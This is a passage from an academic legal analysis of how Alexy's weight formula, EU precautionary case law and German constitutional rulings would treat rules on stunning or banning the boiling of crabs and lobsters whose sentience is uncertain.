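If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the aim and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, the two are tied and the legislature may decide either way. As Borowski points out, this gives the government the benefit of the doubt. It must avoid acting disproportionately, but it does not have to show that the gain is greater than the loss.

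The numbers double at each step because Alexy thinks that rights resist interference more and more strongly as the interference becomes more severe. He illustrates this with a finer scale of nine steps from 1 to 256. A life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street would be the most serious interference for the most trivial reason, so freedom would outweigh tidiness by 256 to 1. He advises against a much finer scale because a judge can explain why a restriction is at the lower end of serious, but could hardly explain a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate".

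Alexy applies the formula to the court's 1994 decision to uphold the criminal ban on cannabis. The judges had found no scientific knowledge that settled how dangerous the drug was. Alexy grades the ban as a moderate restriction (2) and treats its restriction of liberty as certain. If cannabis is a serious danger (4) and the evidence for this is plausible (1/2), the result is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie, so the ban stands. One judge dissented because he thought the danger slight. If the danger is slight (1), which was also plausible (1/2), the result is 2 / (1 × 1/2) = 4, and the ban is unconstitutional. Alexy argues that parliament was free to act on either premise because the two were equally reliable.

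### Rule A and Rule B in numbers

Suppose a German court applies the formula to the two rules for crabs and lobsters, and gives the freedom to pursue a trade and the protection of animals equal abstract weight. Borowski makes a similar assumption in an example about power station filters, giving a business's freedom the same weight as the constitutional clause protecting the environment and animals. Suppose also that boiling an animal alive would be a serious harm if it can feel (4), that the burdens on people are certain (1), and that the evidence for sentience is plausible (1/2).

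Rule A is a light restriction, so the result is 1 / (4 × 1/2) = 0.5, and the rule stands. Rule B is a serious restriction for someone who loses his trade, so the result is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the rule fails. If the claim of sentience is only "not evidently false" (1/4), Rule A gives 1 / (4 × 1/4) = 1, a tie, and the legislature may choose whether to adopt the stunning requirement.

| Cost to people | Sentience certain (1) | Sentience plausible (1/2) | Sentience not evidently false (1/4) |
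|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1), as with Rule A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4), as with Rule B | 1 | 2 | 4 |

As the table shows, under the epistemic law a light measure can be upheld on weak evidence, a moderate one needs plausible evidence, and a serious one needs certainty. Even if it were certain that lobsters suffer, the case for Rule B would only tie with the case against it, though a tie is enough to uphold the rule.

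A legislature that wants a ban can therefore look for better evidence or make the ban less burdensome. If it compensated the boat owner and gave him some years to change trades, a court might grade the restriction as moderate. The result would then fall from 2 to 1, and the current evidence would be enough to uphold the ban.

The grade for the aim also depends on what happens without the measure. If stunning were already compulsory, cooks would boil fewer conscious animals, or none, even without a ban. The remaining harm might be moderate, and Rule B would then give 4 / (2 × 1/2) = 4. The case for a ban therefore weakens as stunning becomes more effective.

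The numbers overstate the case for Rule A in one respect. The rule depends on two doubtful factual premises, that crabs feel and that stunning spares them pain, and Alexy has no rule for combining two doubtful facts on the same side. If a court treated each premise as plausible and multiplied their values, the reliability would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and Rule A would only tie. Rule B does not have this problem, because there is little doubt that it would work.

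### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

In 2003 Alexy described R as the reliability of empirical assumptions. By 2014 he had divided it into empirical and normative reliability, which he multiplied together. Empirical reliability concerns facts, such as whether a crab feels anything. Normative reliability concerns the grades, such as whether it is right to call a crab's pain a serious harm.

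This division suits the debate about crabs, because some people, such as Peter Carruthers, would disregard an invertebrate's suffering even if it were real. A court that took his view seriously might treat the premise "a crab's pain is a serious harm" as plausible but not certain. If the factual premises are also only plausible, the reliability on the animal's side is 1/4, and Rule A produces a tie.

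If the facts and the value judgement are both only "not evidently false", the reliability is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Rule A then gives 1 / (4 × 1/16) = 4, so even a duty to buy a stunner is disproportionate. Alexy welcomes this result in general, because he thinks premises this poor should leave even the strongest reason for restricting a right with almost no weight. But the two kinds of doubt probably occur together most often when the subject is animals. Someone who doubts both that crabs feel and that their feelings matter can twice reduce the case for protecting them.

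### Who has the right decides who needs the proof

The epistemic law applies when the state interferes with a constitutional right, and in the dispute about Rule B, only people have such rights. Because the state interferes with the boat owner's trade, it needs reliable premises, including that lobsters can suffer. The boat owner does not have to prove that lobsters feel nothing. The stricter the measure, the closer the state must come to proving sentience.

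If a constitution gave lobsters a right not to be boiled alive, a state-run canteen that boiled them would seriously interfere with that right. If the canteen's defence were that lobsters feel nothing, that claim would have to be close to certain, and the canteen would lose because nobody can establish it. The experimental evidence about lobsters is the same as in the boat owner's case, but uncertainty would protect the lobster here because the lobster, rather than the owner, holds the right.

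Alexy's theory supports this reading, although he did not write about lobsters. In the 2014 article, he notes that both laws of balancing start from the weight of the interference with the affected right, which he calls the Archimedean point of balancing. He adds that if uncertain premises count at all, a right is better protected when judges choose the premises most favourable to it. In a case about lobsters, the most favourable premise would be that they are sentient.

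The wording of the imagined right matters. If the constitution gave lobsters a right not to suffer, the canteen could reply that if lobsters feel nothing, it has not interfered with that right, so the epistemic law does not apply. A right not to be boiled alive avoids this reply, because the cook infringes it whether or not the lobster feels anything.

The formula does not keep this preference for the right-holder. If the lobster's right goes on top, its possible suffering counts as 4 × 1/2 and the cost of a stunner to the canteen counts as 1. The result is 2, so boiling the lobster is unlawful. This is just the inverse of the result for Rule A. Doubt about sentience discounts the lobster's side in both cases, and Alexy accepts that uncertainty weakens attack and defence alike. The formula and the epistemic law differ when the evidence for sentience is merely "not evidently false". The formula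 then gives (4 × 1/4) / 1 = 1, a tie, and the state may go on boiling lobsters to save the price of a stunner. Under the wording of the epistemic law, the state could not rely on the claim that lobsters feel nothing, because it has no proof of this. Someone who borrowed the formula to protect animals would therefore lose part of the protection that the epistemic law offers right-holders.

### Objections to the formula

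Niels Petersen objects that Alexy's arithmetic is illegitimate because light, moderate and serious are only a ranking. A serious restriction ranks as worse than a moderate one, but not as twice as bad. The values Alexy assigns them, 1, 2 and 4, are therefore arbitrary, and 1, 10 and 15 would fit the ranking equally well.

The choice of scale can change the result in the crab case. When sentience is "not evidently false", Rule A ties on Alexy's scale, stands on a scale of 1, 10 and 15 with a score of about 0.27, and fails on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 with a score of about 1.33. The cannabis ban also ties on Alexy's scale, and it would be unconstitutional on both of the others. But with plausible evidence of sentience, Rule A stands on all three scales. Rule B scores 2 on any scale, because the same grade appears in the numerator and denominator and doubt about sentience halves the denominator.

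Alexy replies that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument. He holds that losses of this kind cannot be measured exactly, and that the real premises are judgements for which a court must give reasons. (Whether anyone can compare such different losses at all is a separate dispute.) This reply works when the facts on both sides are certain, because a judge can then compare the grades without the arithmetic. It is less convincing when the facts are uncertain. Giving a serious harm based on plausible evidence the same weight as a moderate harm that is certain requires a rule for how much doubt offsets how much severity. Alexy lets one step down in reliability offset one step up in severity, but nothing in the epistemic law requires that ratio.

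Small probabilities are another difficulty. Suppose experts agreed that a certain shrimp had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient. The lowest reliability on Alexy's basic scale is 1/4, and even on the nine-step version that Borowski sets out, it is 1/256. A judge might instead call the estimate perfectly reliable, since the experts agree, and treat the tiny risk as a light reason, but the lowest grade for a reason is 1. Either way, the basic scale gives a tie, so the legislature may adopt a stunning rule for this shrimp. Multiplying the harm by its probability would instead make the case for the rule 250 times weaker than the case against.

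Alexy would say that legal reasoning works only with coarse grades, not a continuous scale. This does little harm in the case of crabs because, as Birch points out, there is no agreed probability that they are sentient. But it means the formula can't help decide when a chance is too small to count. As an alternative to discounting, Borowski mentions that in some areas, such as criminal law, a premise may have to reach a threshold of reliability before it counts at all. Birch's condition that sentience be a realistic possibility works similarly.

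David Duarte's *Una vez más* (2026) argues that Alexy should not have merged the two laws, because each is a separate limit and a measure that breaks either is disproportionate. In the formula, a good score on one can offset a failure on the other. Suppose a ban would cause a serious loss by ruining some fishing towns, and would bring a moderate gain in animal welfare. The ban breaks the substantive law, but if the gain is certain and the evidence of ruin is thin, the formula gives (4 × 1/4) / (2 × 1) = 0.5, and the ban passes.

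Duarte would apply two tests. The importance test divides the gain by the loss, the certainty test divides the certainty by the loss, and each result must be at least 1. If certainty is graded 4, 2 or 1, Rule A passes both tests on plausible evidence. Rule B passes the importance test (4 / 4 = 1) but fails the certainty test (2 / 4 = 0.5). These verdicts match Alexy's, but Duarte's tests also show that the ban fails because the evidence is too weak for so severe a measure. A legislature that knew this could fund research instead of arguing about how much lobsters matter.

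Duarte also asks why doubt should always reduce a weight. If judges are unsure how severe a loss is, it may be worse than they think. A boiled crab, for example, may suffer either less or more than estimated. Doubt about sentience is different, because it adds only the possibility that there is no suffering at all. It makes sense to discount for that possibility, but a court that applied the same discount to doubts about severity would be biased against the animal.

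Some critics think Alexy's account has become too elaborate. *The role of formal principles in weighing fundamental rights* (2021) warns that it could turn into a rigid, artificial and over-refined rationalisation. By Alexy's count, the version with two kinds of reliability allows 6,561 combinations of grades, more than judges are likely to work through.

Petersen also objects that the court does not reason this way when it matters most. Alexy offers his theory partly as a description of German case law, and Petersen agrees that it describes two kinds of case well. The first is a conflict between private parties, like the dispute between *Titanic* and the officer, or the Lebach case of 1973, in which the court stopped a television documentary about a crime because it would have identified a convict about to leave prison. The second is a case in which the judges uphold a law, as they did with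 tobacco warnings and cannabis. But when they use balancing to strike a law down, they mostly rely on narrower grounds, such as inconsistency. In nearly all the remaining decisions of this kind, the law concerned crime or criminal procedure, and the judges only trimmed it, for instance by shortening the list of offences for which the police could use a certain method.

This is a serious objection to the formula as a description, but it does not refute the formula as advice on how to reason, or proportionality itself. Petersen defends a modest version of the test, in which judges have considerable discretion when they balance, as they do elsewhere in their work, and use it with restraint against parliament. He thinks Alexy's stronger claims make proportionality harder to defend, and recalls that the lawyer Christoph Engel once called Alexy a disguised but forceful critic of proportionality.

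The formula is therefore a better guide to Rule A than to Rule B. A court that upheld the stunning requirement could follow Alexy's steps almost exactly, weighing a small, certain burden against a serious but uncertain harm. A court that objected to the ban would probably look for one of the narrower grounds.

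## How EU law joins proportionality to precaution

In the German approach, the weaker the evidence behind a measure, the less the measure may restrict people. Under European Union law, an authority must first have enough scientific support for a risk to justify acting at all. Without that support, it loses in court even if its measure is mild. With it, the authority may act before the risk is proved, but the measure must still be proportionate. The suitability stage does not stop a legislature from protecting even yeast, so such a threshold would be useful when a being's sentience is in doubt.

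### The Commission's guidelines

The EU treaties prescribe precaution only for environmental policy and do not define it. By the late 1990s, the EU was also relying on it in food and health policy. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting British beef during the "mad cow" crisis, ruling that the EU's institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a health risk are fully apparent.

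The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied the principle. One purpose of the document was to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

The Commission separates the decision to act from the choice of measure. Before an authority can invoke precaution, someone must have identified a potentially harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as completely as they can. Precaution applies if the risk is still too uncertain to determine. The scientists should attempt four steps:

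1. Identify the hazard, meaning the agent that may do harm.
2. Describe the nature and severity of the harm.
3. Estimate how likely exposure is.
4. Combine these into an estimate of the risk, including its uncertainties.

For boiled crabs, the first and third steps are manageable, since the agent is hot water and officials could estimate how many crabs are boiled without stunning. The second step is difficult because nobody can describe how bad boiling is for a crab without assuming that the crab feels something.

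The Commission allows an authority to act despite such gaps, without proof of cause and effect or a numerical probability. The authority should also take account of a minority scientific view held by credible scientists. When data are inadequate, a cautious assessor may assume the worst case, although the Commission warns that combining several worst-case assumptions exaggerates the risk. An assessor of Rule A, the stunning requirement, could easily combine too many by assuming that crabs feel, that they feel intense pain throughout the boiling, and that the stunner only paralyses them. The last assumption would also support Rule B, the ban on sales, rather than stunning.

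Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a political decision. The authority may do nothing, fund research, warn the public or pass a binding law. If it acts, the Commission expects the measure to meet five criteria:

1. Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection the authority has chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. The authority should consider milder options that protect equally well. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another.
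2. Non-discrimination: the authority should treat comparable situations alike unless it has objective grounds for a difference.
3. Consistency: the measure should be comparable to those already taken in similar areas where the scientific data are complete.
4. Costs and benefits: the authority should compare acting with not acting, in the short and long term. The comparison includes public acceptability as well as money, and public health weighs more than economic interests.
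5. Review: the authority should re-examine the measure as the science develops.

The first criterion leaves a lot open, because the authority chooses the level of protection against which the measure is judged. If it decides that crabs should face almost no risk of a painful death, Rule B looks proportionate. If it accepts a moderate risk, Rule A is enough. The ban on aiming at zero risk limits this somewhat, but a legislature could still require very low risk.

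Consistency is a more useful check on the two rules, and Birch later borrowed it for his own tests. Nobody seriously doubts that pigs can suffer, yet EU law does not ban the sale of pork. It only requires slaughterhouses to stun pigs, with an exception for religious slaughter. A stunning rule for crabs would therefore match the law on pigs, while banning the sale of crabs would go much further for an animal whose sentience is uncertain. A supporter of the ban could reply that stunning works on pigs and may not work on crabs, but a quick mechanical kill would largely solve that problem.

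Review works less well for sentience. The Commission calls precautionary measures provisional, but they have no fixed end date and may stay in force as long as the scientific data are inconclusive and society considers the risk too high. World trade rules on food safety and animal and plant health also require a government that relies on insufficient evidence to seek better evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time. Researchers might establish within a few years whether a stunner suppresses a lobster's neural activity. They are much less likely to establish whether the lobster feels anything, so a provisional stunning rule could last for generations.

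### Antibiotics in animal feed

The leading case is about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in low doses to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that related drugs would stop working for hospital patients. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, to annul the ban.

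The evidence did not strongly support the Council's case. In *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002), the Court of First Instance noted that both sides accepted that science had not proved the risk was real or serious. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, adds that Danish doctors did not yet use the related drugs on people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread from animals to humans, but the committee replied in a single sentence that it contained nothing new.

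The court upheld the ban. Under its test, an authority that acts on a risk must have a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, carried out by independent, transparent experts whose work is of high quality. The assessment must contain enough scientific indications, on the best data available at the time, to support the conclusion that the risk exists. An authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture, but the court cannot demand conclusive evidence, because precaution would then be pointless.

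An authority may also reject its expert committee's advice. It must first examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a reprint of the court's press release. Segnana notes that the authority's reasons must be at least as scientific as the opinion it rejects. The Council met this standard because it relied on parts of the committee's analysis and on three studies that linked virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people.

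Once the Council had done this work, the judges gave it wide discretion. Pfizer argued that Denmark was treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics were coming, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance is virtually irreversible, that doctors need several drugs to choose from, and that vulnerable patients may legitimately be protected. It held that the ban was not disproportionate. Segnana approves of judges being fairly strict about the scientific procedure and lenient about the decision, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should accept.

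On the same day, the court decided a companion case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. The text of that judgment on Lexploria, a legal database, records a broad consensus among experts that the main cause of resistance was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine. The ban therefore probably dealt with a secondary cause, but the court still upheld it. The Council had not asked its committee about bacitracin zinc, but the judges accepted that the Council could treat a whole class of antibiotics alike, given what scientists knew about other members.

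This resembles Britain's decision to protect all decapods, although scientists had tested only some of them. The reasoning is stronger for antibiotics, because laboratories can observe that bacteria that resist one drug in a class can also resist others in it. Nobody has observed a comparable link between the feelings of a crayfish and those of a king prawn.

### Animals as the ones at risk

Pfizer's case was about protecting people, but the Court of Justice's *Jippes and Others* (2001) was about danger to animals. Ms Jippes, who kept four sheep and two goats as a hobby in the Netherlands and meant to let them die of old age, asked for permission to vaccinate them during that year's foot-and-mouth epidemic. EU law banned preventive vaccination and relied on slaughtering infected herds. She and two branches of an animal-protection society argued that the ban was disproportionate and that EU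 law contained a general principle of animal welfare, under which nobody may expose animals to unnecessary suffering.

The court found no such principle. Animal welfare was not among the objectives of the treaty, and a protocol telling the institutions to pay "full regard" to it covered only certain policies and deferred to national customs and religious rites. But the court did treat the protocol as an obligation, and held that judges could check compliance when they reviewed a measure's proportionality. An animal's welfare therefore counts in EU law as an interest that the legislature must consider. (Since 2009 the duty has been in the main treaty, which calls animals sentient beings but keeps the exception for customs and rites.)

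The court reviewed the ban lightly because the Council had wide discretion in agriculture. It asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", not whether it was the best or the only possible policy. It judged the Council's forecast on the information available when the Council made it. The Council had relied on a study from 1989. Vaccinated animals could still carry the virus, no test could tell them from infected ones, and other countries would restrict imports from a vaccinating state. Governments defending the ban said the alternative meant vaccinating 300 million animals twice a year.

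Jippes had offered to have her animals tested and then isolated. The court rejected this milder alternative because many other owners could ask for the same, and checking on them all would take resources needed to fight the disease. It said the effect on individual owners might be "regrettable", but held that the Council had to consider the health of all livestock.

Everyone in the case assumed that sheep and goats can suffer, but this assumption gave the animals little protection. On this approach, proof that lobsters are sentient would not entitle them to Rule A, but it would oblige the EU legislature to take their welfare into account. A court would probably accept any reasonable explanation of how the legislature had done so.

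The Court of Justice was more demanding in *Andibel* (2008), where a member state had restricted trade. Belgium allowed people to keep only mammals on an official list. Associations of breeders and pet traders objected that the list excluded animals lawfully sold elsewhere in the EU. The court accepted animal welfare as a legitimate aim and did not rule out such a list, but it set conditions for the Belgian courts to check. Belgium had to draw up the list using objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It also had to let anyone apply to add a species, through an accessible procedure that ended within a reasonable time, and challenge a refusal in court.

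Belgium could refuse to list a species only if keeping it posed a genuine risk to animal welfare, human health or the environment, and only after a detailed assessment using the most reliable scientific data. If the studies were inconclusive, precaution could still justify the refusal, provided that real harm to human or animal health or the environment remained likely if the risk materialised.

*Andibel* is the closest of these cases to a national version of Rule B. It confirms that a state can use precaution for the sake of animals, and that it must have evidence about the particular species. But the doubt was about how a mammal would fare in someone's house, or what it might do to people or wildlife if it escaped, not about whether mammals can feel.

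### The pesticide cases and the burden of proof

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, because of the danger to bees. Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021) reports that farmers could no longer use them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals but could still use them on other crops, such as sugar beet. The EU had approved all three years earlier, but it had since considerably tightened its requirement that pesticides have no unacceptable effects on bees, and the European Food Safety Authority, its scientific adviser, had identified risks.

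Two manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, challenged the restrictions and lost in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), decided by the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance). Bayer wanted a comprehensive risk assessment before any restriction. According to Soil and Health, a New Zealand campaign group, the court replied that an exhaustive assessment cannot be required where precaution applies, because the principle is meant for situations of scientific uncertainty. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021. A Bayer spokesperson complained that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to reopen approvals on the slightest evidence.

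The complaint is overstated. On the same day in 2018, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, despite the likely danger to bees, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it. This omission broke the Commission's own fourth criterion, which requires comparing costs and benefits. An authority that skips this comparison can lose in court even when its science is adequate.

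The neonicotinoid cases also show that the burden of proof can move. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's summary of the Commission's guidelines, consumers and their associations must usually show that a product is dangerous. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need approval before sale, the company must instead supply evidence of safety. But the neonicotinoids were already approved, and the Commission reviewed their approval on its own initiative. It therefore had to show that they no longer met the approval criteria, and the Court of Justice of the European Union found that it had.

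For products that do not need approval, the Commission's guidelines allow an authority to place the burden of proof on the producer case by case, but not as a general rule. If the EU allowed lobsters to be boiled only after a fishmonger had shown that they feel nothing, this would amount to a permanent ban. The Commission reasons that a company with a stake in a product can pay for the missing research. That makes sense for a pesticide, which a manufacturer can test on bees, but money alone will not settle whether a lobster feels. A fairer rule would require the trade to show that a method of killing ends a lobster's nervous activity within a set number of seconds. A manufacturer of stunners could test that, while the authority would have to defend the assumption that lobsters may be sentient.

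The pesticide cases are a limited precedent for protecting invertebrates that may suffer, because the judges never had to consider sentience. Researchers could count the harm to bees. In one experiment, colonies exposed to imidacloprid, one of the three insecticides, produced 85% fewer new queens, and a lack of queens endangers a colony whether or not any bee feels anything.

### Whether possible sentience is a risk

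Ferri (2025) finds that precaution has become a general principle of EU law, although parts of its structure are still unclear. None of the cases above settles whether an authority can invoke the principle when the doubt is about sentience rather than toxicity or disease.

The best argument that precaution can cover uncertain sentience starts from the courts' wording. They apply precaution to uncertainty about the "existence or extent" of a risk, and in the Pfizer case the court defined risk in terms of the probability of harm to interests that the law protects. A realistic chance that boiling hurts a crab fits that definition. The evidence for that chance comes from experiments, such as those on anxious crayfish, and an independent team has reviewed it. An agreed probability isn't required, because the World Trade Organization's appeal body has rejected the idea that a risk assessment must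 be quantitative, and the Commission adopted that view. The EU has also legislated on this kind of evidence before. In 2010 it extended its rules on animal experiments to octopuses and their relatives, citing scientific evidence that they can feel pain.

The opposing argument is that research can do more about one kind of doubt than the other. Everyone in Pfizer's case knew what the harm would be, because doctors had seen patients die of resistant infections. Scientists had not established a causal link between antibiotics in animal feed and such infections in patients, but they knew how to look for one. With crabs, the harm itself is in doubt. Researchers can observe how a stressed crayfish behaves, but they have never had a confirmed case of crayfish anxiety to compare that behaviour with. On this view, inferring feeling from behaviour is exactly the unverified conjecture that the court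 ruled out. A lawyer for the trade could add that an interest can be at risk only if the law already protects it, and that EU animal-welfare law does not count crustaceans as animals.

The lawyer's last point is weak against new legislation, since a legislature can decide to protect an interest and regulate the risk to it in the same act. It would matter more if officials tried to protect crabs under an existing law that covers only animals as EU law defines them. The point about verification is more serious, but it would also count against protecting pigs. Nobody has directly observed a pig's pain, and EU law protects pigs on evidence from their behaviour, their nervous systems and their response to painkillers. The inference is safer for pigs because their brains are more like ours, but this is a difference of degree that a threshold of "enough scientific indications" can take into account.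 Crabs and lobsters would probably meet that threshold because there are several independent lines of evidence for their sentience. Penaeid shrimps might well not meet it, unless a court let the legislature treat all decapods as one class, as it did with the antibiotics.

The courts' division between science and politics fits sentience less neatly than it fit Pfizer's case, where scientists estimated the danger and politicians decided whether to tolerate it. Birch's threshold for a sentience candidate combines these two judgments. An EU scientific committee could report what crayfish do and how strongly this suggests feeling, but the Council and the European Parliament would have to decide whether it would be irresponsible to ignore the result. If they decided this openly and then adopted Rule A, a court applying the "manifestly inappropriate" standard would be unlikely to overrule them.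 The guidelines would also allow them to fund more research and leave the lobsters unstunned, because the Commission regards a decision to do nothing as a possible response to an uncertain risk.

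## Animal protection weighed against human rights in national constitutions

EU law requires the legislature to consider animal welfare, but judges rarely examine how well it has done so. Some national constitutions give animals stronger protection. Germany added animal protection to its Basic Law in 2002, Austria made it an aim of the state in 2013, and the Swiss constitution mentions the dignity of living beings. Judges in these countries have had to weigh an animal's suffering against a person's freedom to practise a religion, do research or run a business.

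### Religious slaughter and the German amendment

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgement of the First Senate of 15th January, 2002* (2002) concerned a butcher in Hesse, a Turkish citizen and devout Sunni Muslim, who wanted to slaughter animals without stunning them, as he and his customers believed their religion required. The Animal Protection Act requires butchers to stun warm-blooded animals before bleeding them, but the authorities may exempt those who supply a religious group whose binding rules forbid meat from stunned animals. The butcher had received exemptions until 1995, when the Federal Administrative Court ruled that Islam had no such binding rule.

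The Constitutional Court treated the case as mainly about the man's trade. The Basic Law guarantees freedom of occupation only to Germans, so the judges relied on his general freedom of action and strengthened it with freedom of religion.

At the suitability and necessity stages, the judges considered whether stunning spares an animal much pain, a question that also matters for Rule A, the stunning requirement. Some experts doubted that it does, and the court found that the science was not settled. But parliament's view that it does was consistent with the view of the German animal-protection association, a European convention and an EU directive, and the judges held that it was at least justifiable.

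At the balancing stage, the court gave the butcher's loss great weight. Without an exemption, a devout Muslim could not work as a butcher in Germany. His alternatives were to sell imported meat without being sure how the animals had died, or to sell meat from stunned animals and look for new customers. His old customers would have to give up meat or trust a seller they did not know.

The judges also considered animal protection highly important, and noted that German law regards animals as fellow creatures that feel pain. But the same Act let people kill animals without stunning them in hunting, pest control and emergency slaughter. Because the legislature had made exceptions for practical reasons and tradition, it could hardly refuse one for religion.

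The court therefore upheld the Act but told the authorities to read the exemption generously. A butcher only has to explain convincingly that his religious group considers the rule binding. The state may not judge whether the belief is correct, though it may set conditions on his skill and equipment. The judges unanimously overturned the refusals.

Later that year, parliament amended the Basic Law by adding "und die Tiere" ("and the animals") to Article 20a, which had committed the state to protecting the environment since 1994 (Pestalozza 2014, *Forschung am Tier*). Earlier attempts had failed. The lawyer Carolin Raspé attributes the success partly to the slaughter judgment (*Zur Tierversuchsgenehmigung und deren gerichtlichen Überprüfbarkeit im Lichte des Art. 20a GG*).

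The amendment gave animal protection constitutional rank because only another constitutional value can justify restricting freedom of religion, research or art, which the Basic Law does not allow ordinary statutes to limit. Before 2002, parliament could restrict a fishmonger's trade for the sake of animals, but it had no secure basis for restricting a scientist's experiment. The court was able to weigh animal protection against religion because it had treated the case as one about a trade. Raspé is therefore wrong to write that it refused to do so because animal protection lacked constitutional rank.

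The butcher still had no permit, and animal-protection groups argued that the amendment, which gave animals constitutional rank, had outlawed slaughter without stunning. In November 2006 the Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument, so the case came out as it had before the amendment. The broadcaster DW reported that the court ordered the local authority to issue the permit, under strict conditions, after a nine-year dispute. A paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, records the view that the exemption remains essentially unchanged and that any new balance between religion and animal protection is for the legislature to decide.

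### What a state objective can do

Article 20a is what German lawyers call a state objective. It instructs parliament, the authorities and the courts to protect animals, but it gives nobody a right to that protection. The butcher could go to the Constitutional Court because the state had restricted a right of his own. Nobody can do the same under Article 20a, either for themselves or for an animal. In 2021 the court declined, without giving reasons, to hear a complaint that campaigners had brought in the name of piglets, which farmers were castrating without anaesthetic. (Ordinary statutes can partly fill this gap, and some German states let recognised animal-protection associations sue.)

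A state objective can still justify restrictions on people's rights. It can also give judges reason to weigh the animal's interests more heavily when they interpret a vague phrase in an ordinary statute, such as "without reasonable cause" in the rule against harming animals.

Neither use matters much for Rule A, because the German parliament could have required fishmongers to buy stunners even before the 2002 amendment. The law has always allowed reasonable restrictions on how people do their work. The amendment would do more to support restrictions on a neurobiologist who boiled lobsters in an experiment, because only a constitutional value can justify limiting freedom of research.

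Article 20a also does not specify which animals can suffer, and its wording covers sponges as well as apes. In practice, statutes determine which animals are protected, and their scope varies. The duty to stun before slaughter covers warm-blooded animals, while the ethical test for experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses.

### Experiments on monkeys

Since 1998 a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen has studied perception and attention in macaques. Each monkey sits in a plastic chair in front of a screen, with its head bolted in place and electrodes in its brain, and presses a key when certain signs appear. On working days during test weeks, it gets water only by taking part. The researchers eventually kill the monkeys to examine their brains.

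In 2007 the parliament of the city-state of Bremen resolved to work towards ending these experiments, and in 2008 the authority refused a new permit. The right at stake was freedom of research. Under the Animal Protection Act, researchers may experiment on a vertebrate only if its expected suffering is "ethically justifiable" in view of the purpose, which amounts to a balancing test.

Bremen's higher administrative court ruled for the researcher in 2012, and the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow a further appeal in January 2014. According to Raspé, the Bremen judges held that Article 20a had given the ethical test a constitutional dimension, so they would review the strain on the monkeys in full. They would check the importance of the research only for plausibility, because the constitution protects science. They also held that the authority could not rely on changing public values.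 They found the research outstandingly important and, according to the University of Bremen's *Experiments Involving Macaque Monkeys*, considered the strain moderate at most.

Raspé criticises both findings. The judges inferred the importance of the research largely from the team's reputation, grants and publications, which show little about the value of this particular experiment. The expert reports neither proved nor ruled out serious suffering in the monkeys, and the court resolved the doubt in favour of research without appointing its own expert. She argues that constitutional protection is ineffective if the animals must lose whenever their suffering is unproved.

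In the slaughter case, doubt had instead favored animal protection, because the judges respected parliament's earlier decision that stunning helped, even though nobody could prove it. In Bremen, parliament had left the weighing to the permit procedure, and the law entitled the researcher to a permit if he met the conditions. An advocate for crabs would therefore do better to get a specific rule such as Rule A into a statute than to rely on a general clause that officials must apply case by case.

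Raspé supports a rule that some German writers call *in dubio pro animale*, or "when in doubt, for the animal". If the available evidence does not rule out that an animal suffers considerably, people must refrain from the act in question, provided they would reach the same conclusion for a human. This is reasonable for macaques, whose reactions to thirst and restraint resemble ours, but it would be far too strong for lobsters. Nobody would boil a human who might be conscious, so the rule would forbid boiling any animal that cannot be shown not to suffer. The rule sets no minimum standard of evidence and disregards the burden of the precaution.

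#### When the evidence fails on both sides

The dispute began again in 2023, when Bremen refused the same researcher another permit. He asked the city's administrative court to let him continue until it decided the main case. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's *Beschluss 5 V 3101/25* (2026) called it undisputed that animals can express pain and suffering. The judges could not determine how much these monkeys suffered or how valuable the research was.

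The city had obtained several expert reports, but the judges found serious faults in them. One expert had worked for an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments, so the judges disregarded her report completely. Another had used a points system to score the strain on the animals, but had not convinced the judges that her method was scientifically sound. A third had assessed the value of the research, but the city had influenced his report and had not shown him earlier, more favourable assessments.

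The court therefore could not carry out the balancing test and instead compared the consequences of the two mistakes it might make. If it stopped the experiments and the researcher later won, the interruption would make his data less comparable, and he would lose grants and staff. If it let him continue and he later lost, the monkeys would have suffered for nothing, and nobody could undo that. It allowed him to continue with 16 macaques, most of which had already had the operation to fit the head holder. He could buy and train ten new ones but not operate on them, because he had not shown that he needed to yet.

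The court's approach is a good way to decide under uncertainty. The judges ordered the precaution that burdened the researcher only slightly, but not the one that would have burdened him heavily. Their approach resembles Birch's comparison of the two possible mistakes about sentience, except that they looked at the particular losses on each side.

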